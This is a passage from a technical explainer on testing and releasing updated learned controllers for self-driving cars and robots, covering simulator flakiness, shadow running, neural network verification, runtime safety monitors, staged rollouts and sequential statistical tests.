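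Other researchers try to limit the number of reruns. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that flaky tests were common in five test setups, and studied whether a trained classifier could recognise them from fewer reruns. *SimFusion* (2026) combines simulators that need little computation with detailed ones, and its experiments repeated a scenario in the detailed simulator when the outcomes were inconsistent. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) prioritises tests with the same outcome in two different simulators. Agreement makes a failure more credible, but this approach would give low priority to a real regression that only one simulator can reproduce.

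### Choosing tests after retraining one part

A full comparison takes a lot of testing if a controller has many parts and developers keep retraining them one at a time. For ordinary code, some tools record which files each test uses and rerun only the tests that depend on a changed file. Qin and colleagues tried this on their robot modules. The tool selected no tests when it tracked source code, because retraining had not changed any of it. It selected every test when it tracked the weight files, because every update replaces one.

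Their alternative starts with a test that needs few resources, in which each module controls the whole task alone. Testers run this once per module and reuse the score. If the old and new modules' scores differ by at least ten percentage points, testers use the scores to decide whether to accept the update. Otherwise, they run the complete controller with the new module in place.

Qin and colleagues applied this to 48 updates of the peg-inserting robot. They counted an update as a regression unless the complete controller's success rate went up, and 24 of the 48 counted as regressions.

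| Method | Updates that needed a full test | Regressions caught, of 24 | Correct decisions, of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module test only | 0 | 13 | 36 |
| Module test, then full test if the scores are close | 24 | 15 | 39 |
| Full test every time | 48 | 12 | 36 |

The full test was the most thorough method but caught the fewest regressions, because it tolerated any drop of less than five points and 12 of the 24 regressions fell within that tolerance. The advantage of the combined method is uncertain. Its three additional correct decisions out of 48 could be chance (p = 0.25), and when the team used separate runs to decide which updates were regressions, the module test alone did better in one of two trials. The combined method appears to have halved the testing without any visible loss of accuracy, although it still let nine regressions through.

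The number of runs behind each score affected how the two methods compared. In an earlier version of the experiment, with 30 runs per combination instead of 100, the full test made the right decision 87.5% of the time and the module test only 64.6%. With 30 runs, each run changes the score by 3.3 points, so few measured drops were small enough to fall within the tolerance. More drops did with 100 runs, and both methods made the right decision 75% of the time. Even 100 runs leave a standard error of about five points on a success rate near 50%, so some of the 24 regressions may be noise.

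The quicker test is also less informative if the module acts late in the task. In a second task, opening a door, one controller never succeeded. Replacing its grasp module with a good one raised its success rate to 83%, but giving it a good place module instead changed nothing, because the attempt had already failed before that module took over. In five of the seven tasks, the modules were either all perfect or all useless when tested alone, so their scores did not distinguish them.

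In ordinary software, engineers call a test selection method safe if it never skips a test that a code change could affect. No such guarantee exists for a retrained network, since a change in its weights can affect any test. Test selection seems better suited to frequent checks during development than to the last comparison before a release.

### A gate and a rollback on a simulated robot

A gate accepts or rejects the new version based on the comparison. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, measured how well a gate works on the same kind of peg-inserting task. They did four training runs of 13 rounds each, with a new candidate after every round. In rounds 5, 8 and 11 of each run, they deliberately damaged the candidate by adding random noise to its weights, which made twelve regressions in all.

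They compared three ways of handling the candidates:

- **Gate:** the candidate and the current version each complete 30 test runs, and the candidate replaces the current version only if its average reward is at most 10% lower.
- **Automatic rollback:** every candidate goes into use, but the previous version returns if the reward falls more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.
- **Neither:** every candidate goes into use and stays there.

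The gate stopped all twelve regressions. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this was almost certain, because they had chosen the amount of damage to exceed the threshold. The damaged versions lost between 16% and 36% of their reward in the gate's tests. The more informative result is that the gate also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged candidates, with rates of 0%, 0%, 40% and 50% in the four training runs. Some of those candidates may really have been worse, since ordinary training can also go wrong, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

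With neither protection, a damaged version reduced the reward by 14.5% on average, and further training repaired the loss in eleven of the twelve cases, usually within about one round. Automatic rollback caught nine of the twelve regressions and was never triggered by an undamaged version. The three it missed were all the regressions in one training run, where the reward fell by 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%, below the 15% threshold. Rollback caught every regression in the other three runs, so an overall rate of nine in twelve would give the wrong impression of how it fails.

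In a follow-up test with different amounts of damage, the milder regressions never triggered a rollback, although some reduced the reward by over 10%. Developers could lower the threshold, but ordinary variation would then trigger rollbacks more often. A rollback also happens only after the bad version has been in control, so it makes sense as a backup to a gate.

Both rules can also miss a series of small losses, because they compare a version only with its recent predecessors. A gate that accepts a loss of up to 10% could accept three losses of 9% in a row, for a total loss of about 25%. The rollback rule has the same problem if the losses come a few rounds apart, since its baseline moves down after each one. Developers can guard against this by also comparing every candidate with a fixed older version.

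A gate that counts only safety violations can also approve a robot that does nothing, like the idle robot arms in Peng and colleagues' tests. A safety layer tested in the same project as the gate removed at least 98% of violations on five of six tasks, mostly by replacing the robot's actions with no movement. The original evaluation had not counted completed tasks.

In this experiment, the gate's test runs and the later "deployment" took place in the same simulator, so there was none of the simulation gap that developers of real robots face.

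### Shadow running, step by step

Shadow running extends the comparison to live inputs while the old version stays in control:

1. Engineers install the new version beside the old one but do not connect it to the steering, brakes or motors.
2. Both versions receive the same sensor data at the same moment.
3. Each calculates an action, and the vehicle carries out only the old version's.
4. A program records how far the two actions differ, along with any warnings or delays.
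5. The software discards the new version's action, and the next sensor data show the result of what the old version did.
6. Engineers review the disagreements and decide which are improvements, which are regressions and which are harmless.

Shadow running can reveal changes that no simulator would. For example, it could catch the version that brakes for manhole steam, because the record would show a request for hard braking while the old version drove on. It also tests the new version with real sensor noise and real delays, and on the vehicle's own computer if that has the capacity to run both versions.

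In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much this stage adds. They used a simulated robot arm with skills for grasping, aligning and placing. For each of the three skills, they built six harmless updates and eight faulty ones. The faults included changed input formats, requests for wider permissions, more aggressive movements and weaker recovery from errors. They tested each update in a sandbox and then in shadow running.

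The sandbox produced 60% of the detections and shadow running produced the other 40%. The sandbox found all the cases of weakened recovery and most of the cases where a version stalled, but none of the cases where a version kept retrying, all of which were found in shadow running. Shadow running also found 17 cases per trial in which a version drifted towards breaking the robot's operating rules, in addition to the 24 the sandbox had found.

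The 40% is a share of detections, not of faulty updates, and one faulty update can set off several detections. There were more than 70 detections per trial but only 24 faulty updates. The team calculated that without shadow running, the process would have caught about 67% of faulty updates instead of 75%. Shadow running was therefore useful, but less so than a reader might assume from the 40%. The 67% figure comes mostly from recalculating recorded results, which the team checked with a few full reruns.

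The experiment's conditions were also very different from those of a fleet on the road. Its "live" inputs came from a simulation, and the researchers had designed the faults themselves. They write that the new version in shadow mode runs in a parallel simulator because a robot has only one set of motors. That presumably explains how they could observe repeated attempts, since a version whose actions have no effect cannot try again after a failure.

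### The consequences a shadow version never meets

In shadow running on a real vehicle, the new version's outputs do not control the car, so its inputs never reflect the effects of its own commands. Suppose it always commands 0.1 m/s² more acceleration than the old version. The record shows a small, constant disagreement that any sensible tolerance would ignore. If the new version were in control and did not correct itself, after 20 seconds the car would be going 2 m/s faster and would be 20 metres further along the road. It might well correct itself once its inputs showed the higher speed, but the shadow record contains no evidence either way, because the old version kept the car at the old speed throughout.

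Larger decisions cause a different problem. If the new version selects a lane change and the old one doesn't, the car stays in its lane. The new version then selects the same lane change every tenth of a second, so over five seconds the program records 50 disagreements about a single decision. None of them shows whether the manoeuvre would have gone well, or whether the driver behind would have made room.

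If the new version remembers its recent actions, engineers have to fill that memory with either the actions it requested, which were never carried out, or the old version's actions, which it would not have chosen. Either choice can make it behave differently than it would in control.

Log replay has the same limitation, although shadow running uses current conditions and a working vehicle. Both methods are more reliable for the parts of a controller whose output doesn't depend much on what the car does next. For example, if the new version predicts that a cyclist will turn left, engineers can wait three seconds and see whether the cyclist did, but they can't check a proposed overtaking manoeuvre that way.

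Engineers can load a moment when the two versions' outputs differ into a closed-loop simulator and run the new version from that point. The simulator has to predict everything that happens next, including how other people react, so the accuracy of the result depends on how well it models them. Developers can observe the real consequences of the new version's actions only by giving it control, which they normally do first in a small cohort.

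## Proving properties over whole regions of input

Simulation, log replay and shadow running check a new version only on the inputs it receives. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a region, even if there are infinitely many, and developers can get it before the new version controls anything. They calculate with ranges of numbers because there are too many possible camera images to check one by one.

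### Bounding a two-neuron network by hand

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use a tiny network with two such neurons as an example:

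a = ReLU(x)
b = ReLU(−x)
y = a + b

Suppose x is a car's distance from the centre of its lane, in metres, negative on the left, and y is how much the car should slow down, in metres per second. The developers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.2 when x is between −1 and 1.

Interval propagation replaces x with its whole range and computes the range of each neuron in turn. If x lies between −1 and 1, a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range contains every possible output, but it goes above 1.2, so the proof fails.

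The property is true because y is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1. The bound is loose because the calculation treats a and b as independent. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

Splitting the region at 0 solves this. For x between −1 and 0, a is always 0 and b is at most 1, so y is at most 1. For x between 0 and 1, b is always 0 and y is again at most 1. The two halves cover the whole region, which completes the proof. The split point matters because if the developers had chosen 0.5, the upper bound for the left part would still have been 1.5, and they would have had to split that part again.

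Many current tools reduce the need for splitting by using straight lines as bounds. When x is between −1 and 1, a is at most (1 + x)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and proves that y is at most 1 without any split. In larger networks the straight lines leave gaps too, so the tools also use splitting.

Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete in general, which means that probably no method is fast on every network. Verification tools therefore depend on ruling out most cases without examining them.

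### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues applied their tool, Reluplex, to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a version for unmanned aircraft of ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system that Lee and colleagues stress-tested. ACAS Xu tells aircraft to turn instead of climb or descend. Engineers replaced its original lookup table, which took up more than 2 gigabytes, with 45 networks that need less than 3 megabytes.

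The system has seven inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are at the same altitude, and the previous advisory. The last two select one of the 45 networks, and the other five are that network's inputs. Each network has 300 ReLUs and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn, and strong right turn. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

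Reluplex searches for an input that violates a property. It starts with values that may break some of the network's equations and repairs them step by step. If it has to repair the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into the "on" and "off" cases. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no violating input exists.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
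| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder close, straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| Intruder close, straight ahead and moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 3 hours |
| Four properties that require a particular advisory in a particular region | 1 each | All proved | 5 to 50 hours each |
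| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The regions are very specific. In the third row, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and both aircraft fly at 960 feet per second or more.

A violation does not always mean the network is wrong. The engineers judged the 35 violations in the second row acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. The violation in the last row was a real discrepancy with the lookup table. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and the engineers planned to fix it by retraining.

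### What tools can prove in 2026

Verification has become much faster since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on networks with between about 100 and 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It settled all 186 problems on the ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 parameters each. Every one was settled within the 116-second limit, and many took about two seconds.

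The largest network was VGG16, an image classifier. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, but each covers only small changes to one given picture. In another benchmark, based on indoor robotics, the best tools proved 93 of 100 properties about a moving camera, with movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. No tool proved any of the 45 properties for networks that recognise traffic signs, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them.

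The tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, although α,β-CROWN did so only once. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### From the network to the closed loop

A correct proof about a network does not show that the aircraft is safe. The property in the third row of the table rules out "clear of conflict" in one head-on situation, but it does not establish that the aircraft can turn fast enough or that the advisory a second later will not cancel the turn. Proving that two aircraft never collide requires combining the network with equations for how the aircraft move.

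Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove properties over whole regions of input for the ACAS Xu networks. They made the task as easy as possible for the system by assuming perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows every advisory exactly and immediately.

The analysis worked backwards from near collisions, in which two aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. It divided these into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. For each group, it calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and ran the collision-avoidance networks to check whether they would have issued the advisory that led there. It repeated this second by second until no earlier state was possible or the aircraft were more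 than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. It rounded each state to a grid to keep the number of network runs finite.

The search usually found a collision within a minute, and the original system without rounding also led to a collision from the same starting point. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left to a strong right turn seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees.

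Random simulation was much worse at finding these cases. When the aircraft's vertical separation was shrinking, 150 million simulations produced only about seven near collisions, all with the aircraft flying at 343 feet per second or less. The backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

Bak and Tran obtained a safety proof for speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof applies to a system that rounds its inputs and checks for collisions once a second, so developers who wanted to rely on it would have to build the same rounding into the aircraft's software.

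Another approach is to find a set of safe states that the system never leaves under the controller. If every state in the set leads to another state in the set one step later, the system stays inside forever, so a proof about one step is enough. The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this kind, with the controller and the equations of motion combined into one network. The best tools settled all 12, with six proofs and six counterexamples, but these systems had only two to six state variables. Closed-loop tools are still improving. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that one called CLIPPER solved more problems from a 2025 competition than the previous best tool of its type.

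All closed-loop proofs depend on the equations of motion. If a real car brakes less well than the car those equations describe, the proof may not hold for it, just as a good simulation result may not.

### Rounding in real hardware

Most verification tools prove properties of a network that calculates with exact numbers, but computers round their results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0. If the computer subtracts before adding 1, it gets 1. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, the answer is 1 either way.

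In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid a trigger that depends on numerical precision in a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network was right 98% of the time in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.1% of the time in 32-bit arithmetic. Every verification tool they tested missed a trigger of this kind. They also built networks whose output changed with the order of additions, which can depend on the hardware, the software library and even the number of images processed at once.

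These networks were deliberately built to fool the verifier. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the output only slightly, though even a slight change can violate a proved bound that holds by a small margin. But Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, also searched an ordinary trained network and found inputs that contradicted a verification tool's results for it.

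A new chip or software library can therefore invalidate a proof even if the weights stay the same. Szász and colleagues say that the bounds would be valid if the tool used the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the deployed network. Developers would then have to keep all three constant, which is difficult on hardware that runs many calculations in parallel.

### Requirements that nobody can write down

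A tool also needs an exact definition of the inputs that a property covers. For ACAS Xu this is easy, because distance and speed are numbers. To prove that a car always stops for a stopped school bus, someone would have to define which combinations of pixel values show such a bus. Nobody knows how to write that definition, which would have to include buses in fog, buses half hidden by a lorry and buses with a broken light, and exclude a picture of a bus on an advert.

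Many image properties start from one picture that a person has already labelled, such as a photograph of a bus. A proof that small changes to this picture don't affect the result is useful against tampering or sensor noise, but it doesn't cover a photograph of a different bus.

A partial solution is to use another network to describe the images. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses a network that generates camera images of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one for the vehicle's distance and four that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The tool treats both as one network and tries to prove that the second network's estimate is close to the distance given to the first. The best tools settled 20 of 21 such problems, with eight proofs and 12 counterexamples. These proofs cover a whole range of scenes, but only scenes that the generator can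 produce.

### A small checker that can override the controller

Since nobody can prove much about a large driving network, engineers often enclose it in a simpler system. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes one such design, in which a monitor checks the learned controller and hands control to a simple safe controller when necessary. Engineers originally developed this architecture to test new controllers and update running control systems safely.

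Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds whether the car could still stop if the learned controller did the worst thing possible until the next check. If the car can accelerate at 3 m/s², it could cover 2.0 metres in that time and reach 20.3 m/s. At a braking rate of 8 m/s², it would then need another 25.8 metres to stop. The monitor therefore starts braking if the obstacle is less than 27.8 metres away.

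This calculation assumes nothing about the learned controller, so it remains valid after every update. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller can drive poorly as long as it keeps the car safe or makes it safe again. The safe controller may not need a proof of its own either. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. In the paper's simulations of groups of F-16 aircraft, neural networks provably avoided collisions even though they occasionally issued unsafe commands.

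The guarantee still depends on its assumptions. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it would need 53.5 metres to stop, so a monitor set to 27.8 metres would act far too late. If the sensors missed the obstacle, the monitor would not act at all. Deciding when to switch is the hardest part of the design, according to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022). If the monitor is too cautious, the car keeps braking unnecessarily.

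A checker also prevents only the failures it checks for. This one would not stop a car from driving past a school bus in the next lane, because nothing is in the way. It also would not stop a new version from braking hard for manhole steam, since it can only add braking. More complex checkers can cover more cases, but they are harder to verify. Waymo's AI-based validation layer, for example, may need verification itself.

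### Proofs after an update

Retraining changes the weights, so a proof about the old network does not carry over to the new one, but developers can run the tool again to check the same property. For networks as small as those of ACAS Xu, they could do this after every training run. If the tool finds a counterexample to a property that the old network satisfied, the new network has regressed, and developers can examine the input that violates the property.

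A timeout is harder to interpret. One benchmark in the 2026 competition consists partly of networks rewritten to be harder to verify without changing what they compute. A new version can therefore time out where the old one passed, even if it behaves no worse.

Developers can also try to prove properties of both versions together, such as that their outputs never differ by more than a set amount in a given region. Katz and colleagues used a similar method in 2017, running two copies of a network side by side. This doubles the number of ReLUs, and they could complete such proofs only for small networks. The competition's new format for writing properties supports several networks at once, which should make these comparisons easier to set up.

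An update can still change behaviour that no property covers. A retrained ACAS Xu network could pass every check in the table and respond differently to an intruder 1,900 feet straight ahead, because the properties for close intruders apply only up to 1,800 feet.

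## Releasing a new version in stages

Once a new version has passed its simulations, comparisons and any proofs, its developers have to let it control real vehicles. They start with a few, so that an unexpected fault does limited damage, and add more of the fleet only while the results stay good.

### The steps of a rollout

A company with 1,000 robotaxis in four cities might first release a new version to 50 cars. Choosing them all from the quietest city keeps the risk low, but the new version will then encounter fewer of the situations most likely to reveal a regression. Developers learn more by choosing the cars at random from all four cities, especially if they compare them with another random group that keeps the old version. Both groups then drive in the same weather and traffic, so a large difference between them is probably due to the update.

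Before the first car receives the update, the developers write down which events they will count, how much exposure the cohort needs, and which result would stop the rollout. The cohort must then run long enough to reach that exposure and for slow faults to appear. For example, a program that gradually fills a computer's memory may run normally for one day and crash the next.

If the cohort passes, the version goes to perhaps 200 cars, then 500, then all 1,000, with a gate before each increase. If the results are doubtful, the developers can pause the release, so the cohort keeps the new version but no other car gets it. If the results are clearly bad, they roll it back.

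### How Waymo approves a release

By 2020, when its cars had driven only 74,000 miles without a human driver, Waymo was reviewing each update, new area and new vehicle before release. It started driverless operation on a small scale and expanded as the system met expectations, an approach it called "purposeful gradualism". Engineers on call around the clock could take all or part of the fleet off the road.

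The guidelines that Favarò and colleagues published in 2025 list twelve criteria for releasing a new version. Some concern predicted behaviour, such as collisions, compliance with traffic rules, and stops that block other vehicles. Others concern the process, such as whether engineers have dealt with every reported bug. Each evaluation method has an owner who writes a report on the release. A committee of senior leaders uses these reports to make a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides whether to release the version. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation starts, which makes it harder to adjust a target to fit a result.

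When the board approves a release, it also sets the schedule for each city, the maximum mileage for the fleet, and each city's share of that mileage. If a version has little experience of heavy rain, for example, the board can give a rainy city fewer miles. During the rollout, additional monitoring checks whether the cars' performance matches what was predicted at the time of approval.

No single criterion automatically decides the outcome. Favarò and colleagues write that one failing indicator is seldom enough to make the risk unreasonable, although single events have blocked a deployment or restricted an active one. Weighing the evidence together makes sense when the criteria measure different things, but it also lets the board approve a version despite a bad result. Outsiders cannot check how strict the board is because the guidelines omit the numerical targets.

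Other developers also struggle to say what is good enough. *In the Driver's Seat* (July 2026), a study of testing at several companies, found that common acceptance criteria were still limited, and its participants reported no generally effective way to define when a system is safe enough.

### How many bad updates a staged rollout can stop

Waymo's guidelines don't include figures on how many faulty releases the stages have caught, but Microsoft has published such figures for Azure, its cloud computing service. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system of the same name that monitors hundreds of rollouts a day and stops those that seem to cause faults.

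An Azure update goes through test environments called stage, canary and pilot before it reaches production, where it starts in a lightly used region and moves on to busier ones. Several updates may reach the same machines on the same day, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a fault. Gandalf, the system that monitors these releases, counts each fault as a vote against every component that was new on that machine at the time. Faults that occurred before an update count in its favour, because it cannot have caused them. Gandalf gives more weight to faults soon after an update and also checks whether the affected machines are mostly ones that received it. A fast analysis covers the first hour, and a slower one covers 30 days.

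Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software that hosts customers' virtual machines. It stopped 99.2% of the suspicious rollouts before production. About 92% of its alarms were correct, and no bad update of this kind caused a major outage.

Gandalf raised 39 alarms during more than 1,200 regional rollouts of updates to the services that manage the cloud. Two of the alarms were false, and it missed two real faults, so it caught 37 of 39 faults, or 95%. The paper reports that it caught 99.8% of faults, but that figure may be the share of approved rollouts that were harmless.

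Individual cases show why the later stages matter. One network update caused crashes only after 24 to 72 hours, because an installation script had skipped one type of hardware. Another update passed all the early stages and failed in a single region in France, where it exposed a compatibility fault in a different component. In a third case, Gandalf stopped a rollout at the canary stage, but the team responsible decided that its update hadn't caused the faults and let the rollout continue. Gandalf stopped it again at the pilot stage, and the team then found that the update was to blame and the first stop had been correct. A fix was in place by the time customers in the pilot regions reported problems.

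A robotaxi company is unlikely to do as well as Azure, because a fleet of cars has far fewer serious events to count. Azure has millions of machines that continuously report faults, most of which injure nobody.

### How much driving it takes to notice a change

Suppose the developers know the old version's event rate and want to notice if the new version doubles it. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want at least an 80% chance of catching a real doubling. The new version then needs enough exposure to produce about ten events at the old rate.

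If the rate has not changed, the number of events in that exposure follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10. The chance of 16 or more is 4.9%, so the developers can set the alarm at 16 events. If the rate has doubled, the mean is 20 and the chance of reaching 16 is 84%. With only enough exposure to expect nine events at the unchanged rate, the chance of detecting a doubling is just under 80%.

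The table below converts this into driving time for a cohort of 50 cars that each drive 200 miles a day. The rate for hard braking is invented. The others are the rates for human drivers that Kalra and Paddock used.

| Event | Old rate | Miles for ten events | Time for 50 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | 1 per 1,000 miles | 10,000 | 1 day |
| Reported crash | 190 per 100 million miles | 5.3 million | 1.4 years |
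| Reported injury | 77 per 100 million miles | 13 million | 3.6 years |
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 917 million | 251 years |

A cohort can therefore detect a doubling of hard braking overnight, but detecting a doubling of crashes would take 17 months, longer than any company will wait at the first stage. Even the full fleet of 1,000 cars would need 26 days for crashes and over 12 years for deaths. If the old version crashes a tenth as often as human drivers, these times are ten times as long, so a doubled crash rate is harder to notice in a safer fleet.

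Smaller changes take much longer to detect. Detecting a 20% rise requires enough exposure to produce about 170 events at the old rate. If the developers have to measure the old rate in a comparison group of the same size, each group needs roughly twice as much exposure as in the table.

Behaviour in a specific situation can be just as hard to measure. If the fleet meets 40 stopped school buses per million miles and the old version makes a mistake at 1% of them, then at that rate the cohort would have to drive 25 million miles, which would take almost seven years, to make ten mistakes.

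A behaviour that the old version never showed is easier to notice. In the earlier example, the new version braked for manhole steam on two of every 1,000 trips. At that rate, the cohort has a 95% chance of braking for steam at least once in 1,500 trips. Fifty cars making 15 trips a day could complete those in two days. But someone still has to recognise the braking as a new kind of event rather than file it with ordinary hard braking.

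### Checking the results every day

The threshold of 16 events is valid only if the developers look at the results once. In practice they want to look every day, because waiting for the planned end could leave a dangerous version on the road. But each extra look increases the probability of a false alarm. With an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five evenly spaced looks and 25% after 20, and it keeps rising as long as the testing continues.

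A sequential test uses a stricter threshold that allows for all the looks. Abraham Wald developed the best-known one, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. Let m be the number of events expected so far at the old rate, and k the number that have occurred. The test compares how probable k events are if the rate has doubled with how probable they are if it has not. For a Poisson distribution, the ratio is

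L = 2ᵏ × e⁻ᵐ

Every event doubles L, and every uneventful mile reduces it slightly. If the rate has not changed, these effects balance on average, so L behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar in a fair game. The gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, however long the game lasts. If the developers raise the alarm only when L reaches 20, they can check it after every mile and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

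This test has a higher threshold, requiring 19 events at the point where the single look required 16, but it can stop early if the new version is very bad. If the crash rate rises tenfold, the test will raise the alarm after about a month on average with a cohort of 50 cars.

Developers can use the same ratio to decide when to expand the release. If they expand it once L falls to one fifth, a version with a doubled crash rate has at most a 20% chance of being expanded. A cohort without any crashes would reach this point after about 850,000 miles, or 85 days. Each crash would add 365,000 miles to the distance required.

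*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix uses a more general sequential test for new versions of its app. Netflix gives the new version to a small random group of users and compares them with a group on the old one. One measure is the delay between pressing play and the start of the video. The test compares the whole distribution of delays, because comparing only averages would miss a version that is slightly faster for most people and much slower for those with poor connections.

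For each version, the test estimates the share of videos that start within any given time, with a margin of error around it. It raises the alarm when the two versions' margins no longer overlap at some point in the distribution. If α is the permitted error for one version and n its number of observations, a margin that is valid for only one look is

√(ln(2/α) / 2n)

and one that stays valid however often the developers look is

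0.85 × √((ln ln(en) + 0.8 × ln(1612/α)) / n)

With 10,000 observations and α at 0.5%, the margin of error is 1.7 percentage points for a test that looks at the data once and 3.0 for one that can look at any time. Being able to look at any time therefore takes about three times as much data for the same precision. Netflix has enough data to do this. The test detected one increase in delay after 65 seconds, and a fault that prevented some videos from playing after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the previous method would have taken 30 minutes or more. These are two chosen successes, so they show how fast detection can be when events are plentiful, but not how often the test misses a fault.

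Developers can reduce the extra data they need by adjusting for differences between users or devices that are unrelated to the update. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) reports that this clearly shortened a release test at a streaming company.

### Expanding as confidence grows

Developers have to decide how many cars to add next month long before they can measure a rare accident rate. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a rule based on the confidence horizon, which is how much further a fleet can drive before the probability of an accident exceeds a chosen limit.

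The calculation uses conservative Bayesian inference again, but here the assessor needs to supply only one number, P, the probability that the car is safe enough to drive through the whole period without causing an accident. For the case where the car is not that safe, the method assumes the accident rate that gives the most pessimistic forecast.

Suppose P is 80% and the developers want 90% confidence in an accident-free future. Their fleet has completed some amount of driving without an accident. The rule allows it to drive three times as much again. In the worst case, an unsafe car would have had a 60% chance of getting through the past driving, so the probability that the car is unsafe is now

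0.2 × 0.6 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 13%

An unsafe car has a 0.6³, or 22%, chance of completing three times as much driving without an accident, so it has a 78% chance of having one. Multiplying this by the 13% chance that the car is unsafe gives a 10% risk of an accident. A more dangerous car would probably have had an accident already, and a less dangerous one would be less likely to have one in the next period.

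The table shows how large P has to be for other goals.

| Future driving, as a multiple of past driving | P for 90% confidence | P for 95% | P for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

In the last row, the developers need to be almost as confident before the driving as they want to be after it. A clean record can justify moving to the next stage, but it adds very little to a forecast that covers a hundred times as much driving.

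In one example, each test car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, and the developers are 80% confident that the accident rate is at most one in 100 million kilometres. After one car completes a month without an accident, the rule allows three more car-months, so they run three cars for the second month. They have then completed four car-months, which allows 12 more, and they run nine cars for the third month. After 13 clean car-months, they can drive another 39, which takes a fleet of nine 4.3 months. The example assumes that a car that meets the target never has an accident, which is a reasonable approximation for the first 100 car-months.

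The rule does not cover the first month, when the developers have no record and only their original 80% to rely on. The risk in that month could be as high as 20%, twice their limit.

A growing fleet also uses up its horizon faster. If P is high enough for a multiple of five, one clean year supports five more years for a fleet of constant size, but only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, years if cars join at a constant rate from the start. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a fleet of five vehicles that runs on a restricted site for two years and then grows by ten vehicles a month. The horizon drops to about ten months when the expansion begins. If the fleet grows by only three a month for the first year, the horizon never drops below 15 months. Managers can use this calculation to choose how fast to expand.

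However, a single accident reduces the confidence to zero, and the rule applies only if neither the car nor its use changes. After an update, the developers must again work out whether the old version's miles count.

### The case against phased deployment

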